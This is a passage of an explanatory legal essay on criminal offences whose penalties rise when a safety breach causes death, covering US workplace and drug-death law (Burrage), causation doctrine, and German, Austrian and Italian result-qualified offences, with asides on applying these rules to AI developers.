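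Dominguez survived with permanent brain damage. The workplace safety crime requires a death, so Elias had not committed it, even though OSHA cited him for wilful violations. The jury convicted him of submitting the false permit and of environmental crimes, including knowing endangerment. The judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. If Dominguez had died in a tank that contained no hazardous waste, the maximum sentence for wilfully breaking the safety rules would have been six months.

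### California and New York

California's labour code has one safety crime that requires no harm and a more serious one that does. Under section 6423, an employer or supervisor who knowingly or negligently commits a serious safety violation can get six months in jail and a $5,000 fine. Federal law allows the same jail term for a first wilful violation that kills someone. Under section 6425, a wilful violation that causes an employee's death, or permanent or prolonged impairment, carries up to three years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or $1.5 million for a company.

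Negligence is enough for the first crime, but the second requires wilfulness as well as harm, so an employer who negligently causes a death does not commit the more serious labour-code crime. California also defines "wilfully" more broadly than Judge Easterbrook did in *Ladish*. In California, the word means acting on purpose, and prosecutors do not have to show that the employer knew the law.

Section 6425 applies to any employee who directs the work, including managers whom the federal crime does not cover. After a worker died in an industrial pressure cooker at a Bumble Bee Foods tuna plant in 2012, prosecutors charged two managers as well as the company. Bumble Bee agreed in 2015 to pay $6 million to settle its part of the case.

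New York relies on its ordinary laws against homicide and assault. Carlos Moncayo, a 22-year-old construction worker, died in April 2015 when an unsupported trench collapsed in Manhattan. In 2016 a judge convicted the general contractor, Harco Construction, of manslaughter and fined it $10,000, then the standard maximum for a company convicted of any felony. In December 2022 the state enacted Carlos' Law, which raised that maximum at least fiftyfold where a company is criminally responsible for an employee's death or serious injury. The law does not make it a crime to have an unsafe trench that has not collapsed.

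### The campaign to strengthen the federal workplace crime

Members of Congress have tried for two decades to bring the federal workplace crime closer to these other laws. The main bill is the Protecting America's Workers Act. The version introduced in 2009 would have made these changes:

| | Current law | 2009 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Death | Death or serious injury |
| Maximum prison term for a death | 6 months | 10 years |
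| Maximum for a death after an earlier conviction | 1 year | 20 years |
| Individuals covered | Employers, which rarely includes managers | Also responsible corporate officers |

Uhlmann, who had led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section for seven years, supported the bill in his 2009 testimony to a House committee, *Keeping America's Promise of a Safe Work Place*. He argued that federal prosecutors have little time and spend it on felonies, so a misdemeanour carrying up to six months in prison goes largely unenforced. He also thought prison for managers deters companies in a way fines do not.

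His main example was McWane, a pipe manufacturer. At least 4,600 workers were injured at its plants between 1995 and 2003. A conviction for a worker's death in 2002 cost the company $250,000 and seems to have changed little. From 2003, federal investigators looked into five of its plants, and prosecutors won felony convictions and fines of several million dollars. Employees later told journalists that safety had become a priority. This is some evidence that serious prosecutions work, but it comes from one company, which also faced years of bad publicity.

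McWane can also be used to argue that prosecutors already have the laws they need. Most of the charges came from environmental law and from general laws on false statements and obstruction. Even the workplace crime once brought a fine of $4.25 million, because McWane agreed to base the fine on twice the loss from a worker's death. Uhlmann replied that a court might not accept that calculation if a company contested it. He added that only 9% of workplace deaths in 2007 involved harmful substances or environments, so environmental law cannot help with most of them.

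Employers' representatives objected that heavier penalties would lead companies to fight citations in court instead of fixing hazards quickly. Uhlmann expected the opposite, because in his experience companies settle civil cases faster when a criminal charge is a real possibility. Another worry was that prosecutors would charge junior supervisors. He answered that prosecutors, judges and juries already decide who is most to blame in environmental cases. That answer is reassuring only if one trusts them to use this discretion well.

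Uhlmann also thought the bill did not go far enough, because it still required someone to be badly hurt. In his view, Elias's conduct was equally bad whether or not the doctors saved Dominguez. He therefore wanted to add a crime of knowingly endangering workers. He accepted that a death might affect the maximum sentence, but did not think it should decide whether there was a crime.

The bill had failed to leave committee in each of the three previous Congresses, and the 2009 version did not become law either. Representative Joe Courtney of Connecticut introduced later versions, including one in 2023, but Congress has not passed any of them.

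## Proving that the breach caused the death

When harm raises the penalty for a breach, prosecutors have to prove that the breach caused the harm. American statutes often express this requirement in a word or two, such as "caused" or "results from", and judges decide how close the connection must be. The leading case on these words, *Burrage v. United States* (2014), concerned a heroin sale, but courts have applied its test to other crimes, including the safety violation that killed Eric Roach.

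### The death of Joshua Banka

Joshua Banka, who had used drugs for years, went on a binge in April 2010. He smoked marijuana, injected oxycodone, and bought a gram of heroin from Marcus Burrage. He injected some of the heroin at once and more after midnight. His wife went to sleep at about 5 a.m., shortly after seeing him prepare another batch of heroin, and found him dead in the bathroom a few hours later.

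Selling a small amount of heroin carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. If "death or serious bodily injury results from the use of" the drug, 20 years becomes the minimum and life the maximum. Because the death increases the sentence range in this way, it is an element of the offence.

A toxicologist testified that he had found several drugs in Banka's body, and that only morphine, which the body makes from heroin, was above the normal range for a medical dose. He called heroin a contributing factor but could not say whether Banka would have lived without it. A state medical examiner testified that Banka died from a mixture of heroin, oxycodone and two sedatives. She also could not say whether he would have lived without the heroin, though she thought his death would have been much less likely.

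Burrage's lawyers wanted the judge to tell the jury that the heroin caused Banka's death only if he would have lived without it and if his death was a reasonably probable consequence. The judge instead said it was enough for the heroin to be "a contributing cause". The jury convicted Burrage, and he received the minimum sentence of 20 years.

### Why contributing was not enough

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction for the sale that preceded the death. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "results from" has its ordinary meaning of but-for cause, which requires that the death would not have happened without the drug. In his example, if a baseball team wins 1–0, the win results from its one home run, even though the team also needed good pitching. If it wins 5–2, nobody would say that the win resulted from an early home run that made no difference to the outcome.

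A but-for cause can be one of several causes, and it does not have to be the main one. Poison can be a but-for cause of a sick man's death even if his illnesses contributed, as long as he would have survived without the poison. The prosecution failed in Burrage's case because nobody could say that Banka would have survived without the heroin.

The government argued that this test works poorly for overdoses, because at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. It wanted a drug to count if it contributed to a fatal mixture. Scalia replied that Congress could have written "contributes to" but did not. He also thought the government's test was too vague, because its lawyers could not say how large a contribution had to be. He asked whether it would be enough for the drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%, and thought such uncertainty was incompatible with proof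 beyond reasonable doubt. According to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States*, Justice Samuel Alito did not join the part of the opinion on these policy questions.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. Scalia had relied on earlier rulings that "because of" means but-for cause in discrimination laws, and Ginsburg had dissented from one of them. She voted to reverse because judges should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, a principle called the rule of lenity.

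Scalia also wrote that state courts usually read similar criminal laws in the same way. Johnson (2016), in *Cause-in-Fact After Burrage v. United States*, argues that this is wrong. Many state courts hold people responsible for a death if they contributed to it or hastened it even by a moment. Only one of the three state cases Scalia cited was about a death. The others concerned racially motivated crime and evidence obtained through police misconduct.

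### When either of two causes would have been enough

The Court left open what should happen when a drug would have killed the victim by itself. Suppose someone takes a lethal dose of heroin from one dealer and a lethal dose of cocaine from another. Either drug would have killed him without the other, so neither is a but-for cause. If each dealer had sold him half of a lethal dose, both would be guilty, so applying the test literally favours dealers who sold more.

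One solution is to make an exception for any cause that would have been sufficient alone. Johnson shows that this can also give the wrong answer. In one example, Bob puts deadly poison in Mary's tea, and Dave shoots her dead before it takes effect. Everyone agrees that Dave killed her. But under the but-for test neither man did, and under the exception both did, since the poison would also have been enough to kill her.

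Herbert Wechsler, who led the drafting of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal laws, suggested describing the death more precisely. If two gunmen each inflict a fatal wound, the victim died "from two bullet wounds", and that death would not have occurred without both wounds. But this method would make the but-for test at least as broad as the test the Court rejected, because Banka would not have died of that particular mixture without Burrage's heroin.

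Judges can often avoid the problem. In a 2015 Kentucky case, the victim had more than twice the likely lethal level of oxycodone in her blood and only low or normal amounts of other drugs. The judge could find that she would have lived without the oxycodone, so did not have to decide what the law would be if another drug had been enough to kill her.

The problem may be harder to avoid with AI systems that give information. If someone asks two chatbots about a medicine, gets the same dangerous advice from both and would have acted on either one alone, neither company's breach is a but-for cause of the death. A company could also argue that the user would have found the same advice on a website. Prosecutors would have to disprove this beyond reasonable doubt, perhaps with search records or evidence that the user trusted the chatbot more than other sources.

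### How much the ruling changed

After *Burrage*, the chief federal prosecutor in Vermont warned that the government might be unable to prove its case for some deaths. *When Cause-in-Fact Is, in Fact, Not the Solution* (Weinstein, 2019) found that the ruling had made little difference in practice. Some prisoners had their sentences overturned, though. In one case, a medical examiner had blamed fentanyl for a death, but the victim had also taken several other drugs, and an appeals court held that the evidence did not show but-for cause.

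A person can be convicted under the but-for test even if their drug was dangerous only in combination with something else the victim chose to take. Jerry Burkholder gave a man one tablet of his own prescription Suboxone, an opioid used to treat addiction. The man also drank alcohol and died. Two experts attributed the death to the combination, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld Burkholder's conviction.

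Weinstein also reports that the number of people sentenced under this provision had risen by nearly 200% since 2013. The increase is weak evidence about the legal test, because overdose deaths and prosecutors' interest in them grew over the same period.

She suggests that jurors may not understand but-for cause. James Macleod surveyed nearly 1,500 people about causal language in several laws, and some of them read a short story modelled on *Burrage*. In the version where the victim would have died without the drug, 74% said that death "resulted from" it. Their answers correlated more closely with how much they blamed the dealer than with whether the drug had made a difference. But Macleod was testing what ordinary people take the phrase to mean, and real jurors get an instruction explaining the but-for test, so his result is better evidence against Scalia's account of ordinary meaning than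 against the competence of juries.

An Ohio case shows how prosecutors can prove but-for cause even when the medical evidence is uncertain. In 2019 Carol Seymour bought heroin for a neighbour, who went to his bedroom and was dead about an hour later. He had also taken kratom (a herbal drug with opioid-like effects), a stimulant and an allergy medicine. As with the experts in Banka's case, the pathologist could not say whether he would have lived without the heroin, and an appeals court reversed Seymour's manslaughter conviction.

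The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously restored it in *State v. Seymour* (2026). Justice Hawkins pointed to the rest of the evidence. The man seems to have taken the other drugs regularly and survived. Relatives testified that he had avoided heroin for two years, and his mother saw him sober an hour before she found him. The heroin level in his body was typical of heroin deaths, while overdoses of the stimulant or the allergy medicine are rarely fatal. Hawkins concluded that a court could infer but-for cause from these facts without an expert willing to state it.

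### Whether the death must be foreseeable

In *Burrage*, the Supreme Court had agreed to decide whether the dealer's crime must also be a proximate cause of the death, which usually means that the death was foreseeable. It left this question open because the government had failed to prove but-for cause. Every federal appeals court to decide the question, before or since, has held that prosecutors do not have to prove foreseeability under this drug law.

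The Sixth Circuit joined them in *United States v. Jurmaine Jeffries* (2020), in an opinion by Judge Alice Batchelder. A woman had died with fentanyl "significantly above the lethal level" in her body, and her phone contained messages to Jeffries about buying drugs that day. Batchelder gave two main reasons for not requiring foreseeability. First, the statute requires that death result from *the use of the drug*, not from the dealer's conduct. Second, it is always foreseeable that a drug like fentanyl might kill someone, so there is no point in making prosecutors prove it each time.

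Judge Bernice Donald dissented. She argued that if death is always foreseeable, requiring prosecutors to prove that it was foreseeable would burden them only in the rare case where it was not. She also thought the agreement among the appeals courts was less impressive than it looked, because most of them had written a paragraph or less on the issue and cited one another.

The same court had read the health-care fraud law differently. That law allows up to life in prison "if the violation results in death", and in a 2009 case about a doctor who kept patients dependent on painkillers, the court had held that the fraud must be a proximate cause of the death. Batchelder thought the difference made sense because health-care fraud may consist only of false bills, which nobody expects to kill a patient. Donald replied that a doctor who fraudulently prescribed fentanyl could now face either test,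 depending on which law the prosecutor chose.

Courts have also required both kinds of cause under the workplace safety crime, where the *violation* must cause the death. The wording would matter even more in a law on AI. Suppose a company releases a system without a required safety test, and someone dies. If the penalty rises when death results from *using an untested system*, prosecutors need only prove that the system caused the death. If death must result from *the failure to test*, they must also prove that the test would have found the fault and that the company would then have fixed it or held the system back. The company could argue that the fault was too rare for any test to catch. In DNRB's case, the judge could be confident about what would have happened without the violation, because Roach had asked for the missing equipment.

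### When someone else acts in between

Courts often find that one person's breach was not the proximate cause of a death if a second person then freely and deliberately did something that led to it. Lawyers call anything that comes between the breach and the death an intervening cause, and a superseding cause if it is enough to relieve the first person of responsibility.

English judges strictly apply the principle that a defendant does not cause what another person freely and knowingly chooses to do. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another adult, who injected himself and died. The victim had freely and knowingly chosen to inject himself, so Kennedy had not caused his death.

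American courts usually look at whether the intervening act was foreseeable. A Florida court reversed a drag racer's conviction for killing his passenger because the passenger had grabbed the steering wheel. But even a crime by someone else does not always break the chain of causation. In an example from an American summary of the law on civil claims, a railway negligently hits a truck carrying barrels of cider, at night, in a place known for theft. If thieves take the barrels, the railway is responsible for the loss.

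If a law does not require proximate cause, an intervening act may not be a defence. Judge Abudu's opinion in *United States of America versus Justin Case Lebarron* (2026) gives an example. Lebarron sold drugs from his home in Florida. In January 2020 J.B., a woman who worked for him, went into the bedroom where he kept the drugs, came out, injected herself and died in his living room. Lebarron had told others in the house not to give her drugs because she often overdosed. He wanted to argue that she had stolen the fatal dose.

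The trial judge let Lebarron use this argument to dispute that he had distributed drugs, but not to dispute the cause of her death. Possessing drugs with intent to sell them was enough for the higher penalty, whether or not J.B. was a thief. Because he had an earlier drug conviction, he received two mandatory life sentences.

The Eleventh Circuit upheld them in June 2026, following its own 2011 decision. Abudu wrote the main opinion. In a separate opinion, joined by Judge Robin Rosenbaum, she called the result correct under that precedent but "not the just one". She asked the full court to reconsider the precedent. Judge Gerald Tjoflat dissented and would have ordered a new trial. He imagined burglars stealing pills from a man addicted to painkillers, and one of the burglars taking them and dying. If a jury inferred from the number of pills that the man had meant to sell some, he too could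 spend his life in prison. All three judges therefore thought that the law should require proximate cause, but only Tjoflat thought the panel could help Lebarron without the full court.

Colorado's drug law requires proximate cause. In *The People of the State of Colorado v. Patrick L. Beverly, II* (2025), the state's Supreme Court considered how this requirement applies when a buyer dies by suicide. According to Law Week Colorado, the court held that a deliberate overdose may be an intervening cause, so evidence that the buyer meant to die can be relevant, and that the jury should settle any factual dispute.

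Many of the harms people fear from AI also depend on another person's choice, such as a criminal's decision to use a model to plan an attack. A company whose breach was unrelated to misuse could argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation. The argument would be weaker if the company had left out a safeguard that the law required to prevent that kind of attack, because the rule would show that people had foreseen it.

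### But-for cause and the uninsured driver

The UK Supreme Court held that but-for cause was not enough in *R v Hughes* (2013), the case of the faultless but uninsured driver. But-for cause was easy to prove, because the two cars would not have collided if Hughes had obeyed the law and stayed off the road. But the court held that his presence had merely put his car where the other driver could hit it.

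If the court had asked only the question that American judges ask in drug cases, Hughes would have been guilty. Batchelder's reason for asking only that question would not have applied to him, because driving without insurance does not make a crash more likely the way selling fentanyl makes an overdose more likely. Failing to file an AI system's safety report on time could resemble either breach. If the report would have warned users about a dangerous fault, its absence might contribute to a death. If the company filed a complete report a week late, any death that followed would probably have happened anyway.

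The British rule is also looser because, once prosecutors have shown a fault in the driving, they need only prove that it contributed more than minimally to the death. That is close to the contributing-cause instruction that Scalia rejected. Under British sentencing guidelines for safety offences, courts similarly consider whether the breach was a "significant cause" of the harm.

### When the breach only raises the risk

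In many cases nobody can trace how a particular person died, but there are figures for how often people die with and without the breach. Suppose that the risk of death is *p*₀ when a company follows the rules and *p*₁ when it breaks them. The share of deaths owed to the breach is then:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose doctors use an AI system to choose doses for 10,000 patients. If the company has tested the system properly, each patient's risk of death is 1 in 1,000, so about 10 patients die. The table shows what happens if the company skips the tests and the risk goes up.

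| Risk after the breach | Expected deaths | Deaths owed to the breach | Share owed to the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Twice as high | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 times as high | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 20 times as high | 200 | 190 | 95% |

Scalia asked about a drug that makes death 50% more likely. Such a drug would be the but-for cause of only a third of the deaths among people who took it (first row). For his other two figures, 15% and 5%, the shares are about 13% and 5%.

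The formula depends on some simple assumptions:

- The patients in the two situations are alike in every other way. If the untested system went mainly to hospitals with sicker patients, some of the extra deaths would be due to their illnesses.
- The breach never saves anyone. If the untested system also happened to save some patients who would otherwise have died, the share of deaths owed to the breach would be higher than the formula gives.
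- Both risks cover the same period, and a death counts as owed to the breach only if the patient would otherwise have survived that period. The formula leaves out patients whose deaths the breach merely hastened, although many state courts would count them.

Neither a share of 95% nor one of 50% settles by itself whether the case is proved beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to turn reasonable doubt into a percentage, and the share is an average over a group, while a jury has to decide about one person. Other evidence can greatly raise or lower the probability. For example, a patient's records might show that the system recommended ten times the right dose an hour before she died, or that her doctor ignored its advice. The two risks are also estimates, and a company's experts would dispute them.

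Even if the estimates were exact, a prosecutor who relied on them alone would get the company convicted of some deaths it did not cause. In the last row of the table, a prosecutor who charged the company with all 200 deaths would be wrong about 10 of them, and nobody could tell which 10.

The same figures can leave almost no doubt that the breach killed somebody, because chance could hardly explain a rise from 10 deaths to 200. But if all the patients' records look the same, the prosecutor may be unable to prove that the breach killed any given patient. This is a serious weakness in a law that requires proof of what caused a particular person's death, and it is worst for breaches that slightly increase a risk that is already common. A system that raised the number of suicides among its users by 10% might kill many people, but it would be responsible for only about one in eleven of the suicides.

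A legislature can avoid the need to prove that a breach caused a death by punishing the danger itself, as Congress did for adulterated drugs that have a reasonable probability of killing someone. It can also let the judge decide at sentencing whether the breach caused the harm, which in the United States usually has to be shown to be more likely than not. Figures showing that a breach had more than doubled the risk would come much closer to meeting that standard than the one required for conviction.

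## Result-qualified offences in German and other civil-law codes

Result-qualified offences are crimes whose penalty rises when a specified grave result follows. Civil-law countries, where written codes carry more weight than judges' past decisions, have many of them. Germany has a general rule on what an offender must have foreseen about the harm, while American courts decide this statute by statute.

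### Negligence about the death

Under section 18 of the German Criminal Code, when a law sets a heavier penalty because of a particular result, the offender faces that penalty only if there was "at least negligence with respect to that result" (*Criminal Code*, English translation by Bohlander and Reusch, 2021).

The standard example is bodily injury causing death, under section 227. Ordinary bodily injury carries a fine or up to five years in prison, but if the victim dies, the range is normally three to fifteen years. A death must have been foreseeable, but the attacker need not have intended it. English law requires only a foreseeable risk of some harm when a punch kills, and American appeals courts do not require foreseeability at all under the federal drug law.

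German law once took the same view as those American courts. Medieval church lawyers had taught that anyone who does something unlawful is responsible for everything that follows from it, and the German code of 1871 let courts impose the heavier penalty even for a death that nobody could have foreseen. Parliament added the negligence rule in 1953.

Some crimes require more than ordinary negligence. Under section 251, a robber whose victim dies faces ten years to life in prison, but only if he was at least grossly careless about the death. Gross carelessness means missing a danger that almost anyone would have noticed. Arson causing death has the same requirement and the same penalty. The stricter test makes sense because the victim's death raises the minimum sentence for a simple robbery from one year to ten.

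The base breach must usually be intentional. Universität Tübingen's *Erfolgsqualifiziertes Delikt (Erfolgsqualifikation)* (2023), an entry in a glossary comparing German and Georgian criminal law, explains that Germany no longer has result-qualified offences that combine a negligent breach with a negligent death, though Georgia does. A German manager who carelessly forgets a safety check that would have saved a worker's life cannot be guilty of a result-qualified offence, but can be guilty of negligent killing, which carries a maximum of five years in prison.

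Under section 11, an intentional breach that negligently causes a death counts as an intentional crime overall. German law punishes people for helping with a crime only if the crime is intentional, so someone who hands a friend a bat for a beating can be liable for the victim's death as well as the beating. But the helper must also have been negligent about the death, because section 18 applies to each person separately.

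### The death must come from the specific danger of the crime

If a man punches his neighbour and breaks a tooth, and the neighbour dies in a taxi crash on the way to the dentist, German courts would not convict the man of bodily injury causing death. The punch is a but-for cause of the death, and traffic accidents are arguably always foreseeable, but the law raises the penalty for dangers typical of violence, and taxi crashes are not among them.

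The Universität Tübingen glossary calls this the requirement of a specific danger and traces it to the "exorbitantly" higher penalty. Without section 227, a court could convict an attacker of both bodily injury and negligent killing, but would normally have to sentence within a single range of up to five years. Section 227 raises the maximum to 15 years and adds a minimum of three, an increase that ordinary causation alone can't justify.

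Lawyers disagree about whether the death must result from the injury that the attacker inflicted or whether it is enough that the attack was dangerous. Others think the answer depends on how the law defines the base offence.

In the raised-hide case of 1982, a man pushed over a hunting hide about 3.5 metres high while his uncle was sitting in it, and the uncle broke his ankle. Surgeons operated and sent him home, where he lay in bed without medicine to prevent blood clots. Some weeks later he died of pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. A broken ankle rarely kills anyone, so on the first view the nephew would not have been guilty of causing the death by bodily injury. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, held that he was guilty, because throwing someone from that height can easily kill.

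The court was less willing to convict when victims died trying to escape. In a case it decided in 1970, a man attacked a housemaid on an upper floor, broke her nose and cut her arm deeply. She climbed out of a window to escape and fell to her death. The BGH held that the specific danger was missing because her own conduct had led directly to the fall.

The BGH reached the opposite result in a case from Guben. In February 1999, a group of young right-wing extremists chased Farid Guendoul, an Algerian asylum seeker. He kicked in the glass door of a block of flats to get inside, cut an artery in his leg and bled to death. His pursuers had not touched him. In 2002 the BGH convicted them of *attempted* bodily injury causing death. It reasoned that panicked flight is a natural response to such an attack, so the danger lay in the attack itself.

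German scholars have criticised these decisions as inconsistent, with good reason. The housemaid's flight was just as natural as Guendoul's, and she had already been badly hurt. Even if the later decision is read as a correction of the earlier one, defendants still have to guess how a court will treat the next unusual death. The difference in penalty is large, since negligent killing can be punished with a fine, while bodily injury causing death normally carries at least three years in prison.

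A second person's deliberate act does not always break the link either. In January 2024 the BGH considered a kidnapping for extortion in which one kidnapper intentionally killed the victim. According to *Erpresserischer Menschenraub mit Todesfolge bei vorsätzlicher Tötung des Opfers durch den Mittäter* (2025), a case note in a German student law journal, the court held that the link exists if the death results from how the victim was treated while in the kidnappers' power. Kidnapping is dangerous partly because it leaves the victim at the mercy of violent people.

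The specific-danger requirement would also mean that the uninsured driver in *Hughes* was not liable for the death, because the danger of driving without insurance is that victims go uncompensated, not that they are killed. For AI, the requirement would tie each safety duty to the type of harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a company skipped a required test for whether its model helps people make weapons, and the model then gave a patient fatal medical advice. The company might be liable for breaking some other rule, but the death would not increase its penalty for skipping the test, because the test was not meant to reduce the danger of bad medical advice.

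### From an illegal race to a death

In February 2016 two men raced through central Berlin at up to about 170 kilometres an hour, and one of them hit a car and killed its driver. Illegal racing was then only an administrative offence, and a driver could expect a €400 fine and a month's driving ban. In 2017 Parliament made it a crime under section 315d, with penalties that rise in steps.

At the first step, drivers and organisers of a race face up to two years in prison, even if the road is empty. The same penalty applies to a lone driver who drives recklessly and in gross breach of traffic rules to reach the highest possible speed.

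The second step is a concrete danger to a person or to valuable property. German courts find one when only luck kept anyone from being hurt, such as when a pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second. A near miss is therefore a more serious crime than the race alone. A driver who creates the danger intentionally faces up to five years in prison, and one who creates it negligently faces up to three.

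At the third step, somebody dies or suffers serious injury, or a large number of people are injured. The range is then one to ten years. This step applies only to drivers who intentionally created the danger, so the outcome after a death depends on two states of mind:

| What happens | About the danger | About the death | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is endangered | – | – | Up to 2 years, or a fine |
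| Someone is endangered | Negligent | – | Up to 3 years, or a fine |
| Someone is endangered | Intentional | – | Up to 5 years, or a fine |
| Someone dies | Negligent | Negligent | Up to 5 years, or a fine, for negligent killing |
| Someone dies | Intentional | Negligent | 1 to 10 years |
| Someone dies | Intentional | Intentional | 5 to 15 years, or life for murder |

In German law, someone acts intentionally if he sees that a result is possible and accepts it, even if he would have preferred to avoid it. A driver who accepts that he is putting pedestrians in danger but trusts that he will not hit any belongs in the fifth row. If he also accepts that he may kill someone, he belongs in the last row, as the BGH held in 2020 when it upheld the murder conviction of the driver who caused the Berlin crash.

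It is difficult to prove which of these a driver had in mind. In *Verbotenes Kraftfahrzeugrennen mit Todesfolge* (2024), the BGH allowed an appeal by a driver in a fatal racing case from Ingolstadt and addressed what a trial court must establish before it finds that a driver intended to endanger, injure or kill. Prosecutors could have similar trouble with an AI developer who admits knowing a model was risky but says he expected its safeguards to work.

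Penalties also rise less steeply than in Britain, where the maximum for dangerous driving goes from two years to life if someone dies. In Germany it goes from two years to ten, with an intermediate penalty for causing danger.

### Pollution and nuclear plants

Many basic offences in German environmental law require only that the pollution could have caused harm. Martin Heger, a law professor in Berlin who gave evidence to Parliament in 2026, explains that prosecutors don't have to prove any damage, though damage can increase the penalty. A factory manager who intentionally releases fumes in breach of the rules can face up to five years in prison if the fumes could have made someone ill. If the fumes put someone in danger of death or serious illness, the sentence under section 330 is one to ten years, and if someone dies, it is at least three years.

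Section 330 also treats some harms as sentencing factors. It allows up to ten years in prison for "especially serious" cases and gives examples, such as endangering the public water supply or acting out of greed. A court will normally find a case especially serious if it fits one of these examples, but does not have to. Whether a harm is a sentencing factor or an element of the offence matters less constitutionally than in the United States, because Germany has no separate jury. The same judges, joined in serious cases by lay judges, decide both guilt and sentence.

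These offences usually depend on the breach of an administrative duty, such as a condition in a permit. Petzsche and Bohn (2026), in *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht*, describe the resulting "permit shield", which generally protects a company's managers from prosecution if they obey its permit, even if the permit is out of date and the factory does serious damage. The American workplace crime has a similar gap where no specific standard covers a danger. A law that punished only breaches of an AI licence would have the same gap, which would widen each time the technology moved ahead of the licence conditions.

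Section 330a, on releasing poisons, avoids this problem because it does not mention a permit or administrative duty. Anyone who releases a poisonous substance and so puts someone in danger of death or serious illness faces one to ten years in prison, or at least three if someone dies. Negligently causing the danger carries up to five years. A court may reduce the penalty, or impose none, if the offender voluntarily removes the danger before it does considerable harm. This gives a polluter a reason to act even after the crime is complete, whereas a law that punishes only deaths gives little reason to act until it is nearly too late to prevent one.

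The closest of these laws to AI is probably section 312, which covers people who make or supply defective nuclear facilities or parts for them. It has three steps:

- If the defect endangers someone's life or health, or valuable property, the range is three months to five years.
- If it seriously injures someone, or injures a large number of people, the range is one to ten years.
- If it kills someone, the range is 3 to 15 years.

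The danger must come from radiation or a nuclear reaction, so injuries caused by a badly made staircase at a power station would not count. The legislature has therefore written part of the specific-danger requirement into the offence.

A version of section 312 for AI would let prosecutors charge someone who supplied a defective safety system before it hurt anybody. They would still have to prove that the defect had put somebody in actual danger. If inspectors found the fault before the system was in use, the offence would not apply, whereas the racing offence covers a race even on an empty road.

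### Managers and companies

Managers are easier to prosecute under the German code than under the American workplace crime. Section 14 extends crimes that would otherwise apply only to the owner of a business to anyone the owner has commissioned to run all or part of it. This rule would probably have covered Patrick Doig, the Milwaukee tunnel manager.

German law does not convict companies of crimes, but they pay administrative fines when their managers commit them. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026) would raise the maximum fine from €10 million to €40 million for an intentional crime and from €5 million to €20 million for a negligent one. Neither maximum depends on whether anyone dies, though the authorities consider the consequences, among other facts, when setting the fine. A death that is an element of the manager's crime would therefore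 be a sentencing factor for the company.

The government wrote the bill to carry out a European Union directive on environmental crime, which requires a maximum sentence of at least ten years in prison for the most serious offences when they cause death. For companies, the directive lets each country set the maximum fine at either €40 million or 5% of worldwide turnover. Petzsche and Bohn regard Germany's choice of the fixed sum as a missed opportunity. The two maximums are equal for a company with a turnover of €800 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the percentage would allow a fine of €5 billion, 125 times the fixed sum.

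The bill also adds a penalty of one to ten years for intentional environmental crimes that destroy a large or valuable ecosystem. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, a statement to Parliament's legal affairs committee, Hingst (2026) objected that a result-qualified offence applies only after the catastrophe has happened, and urged a version based on danger. The bill already takes that approach for people, with the same penalty for putting someone in danger of death.

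Austria measures environmental harm partly in money. According to JUSLINE's *§ 180 StGB Vorsätzliche Beeinträchtigung der Umwelt*, an intentional polluter faces six months to five years in prison if the clean-up costs more than €50,000, and the heavier penalties for arson if certain more serious results follow. Money is easier to measure than damage to an ecosystem, and a monetary threshold might work for AI failures that disrupt businesses without injuring anyone.

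### Italy and the ThyssenKrupp fire

Italy, France and China also have offences that combine a safety breach with danger or harm, but liability begins at a different point in each country. The table lists prison terms but not fines.

| Law | Breach alone | Breach that creates a danger | Breach that causes a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, article 437 | 6 months to 5 years | 6 months to 5 years | 3 to 10 years |
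| France, articles 223-1 and 221-6 | Not covered | Up to 1 year | Up to 5 years |
| China, articles 134-1 and 134 | Not covered | Up to 1 year | Up to 3 years; 3 to 7 in especially serious cases |

Article 437 of the Italian criminal code makes it a crime to deliberately leave out, remove or damage equipment meant to prevent workplace disasters or accidents, even if nobody is hurt. If a disaster or accident follows, the minimum and maximum sentences both rise.

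The best-known case under article 437 followed a fire that killed seven workers at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin in December 2007. The company was planning to close the plant and had put off spending on fire safety. Prosecutors charged its managers with failing to install an automatic system to detect and extinguish fires on one production line. According to the final judgment of Italy's highest criminal court, the Corte di Cassazione (2016), prosecutors called the system necessary in the charge because the plant contained pressurised hydraulic oil and things that could ignite it.

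Prosecutors also charged the chief executive, Harald Espenhahn, with intentional homicide, arguing that he had foreseen a fatal fire and accepted it. A trial court agreed in 2011 and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years. The appeal court found that he had foreseen the danger but had not accepted that anyone would die, which made the crime negligent homicide. Aimi (2017) reports that the appeal court reduced his sentence to ten years and gave the other managers seven to nine. The court also applied the heavier version of article 437 and treated negligently causing the fire as part of that offence.

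In April 2014 the Corte di Cassazione struck out that heavier version and ordered new sentences, according to the text of the ruling published by Blitz Quotidiano. The managers remained guilty of the basic crime of omitting safeguards and, separately, of negligent homicide and negligently causing a fire. Sources at the court told Blitz Quotidiano that the omission should count as a crime in its own right, and that the penalties would still be the highest ever imposed for an accident of this kind. Espenhahn's final sentence, upheld in 2016, was nine years and eight months.

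The most famous prosecution under article 437 ended without the heavier penalty for causing harm. This made little difference to the sentence because Italy's negligent homicide law already punished the deaths. That law sets prison terms of two to seven years for causing a death by breaking workplace safety rules, and up to 15 years when several people die. A country with a strong homicide law may gain more from punishing the safety omission itself, which prosecutors can do before any fire.

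Espenhahn was German and did not serve his sentence in Italy. When Italy asked Germany to enforce it, German courts reduced it to five years, the maximum in Germany for negligent killing.

### France and China

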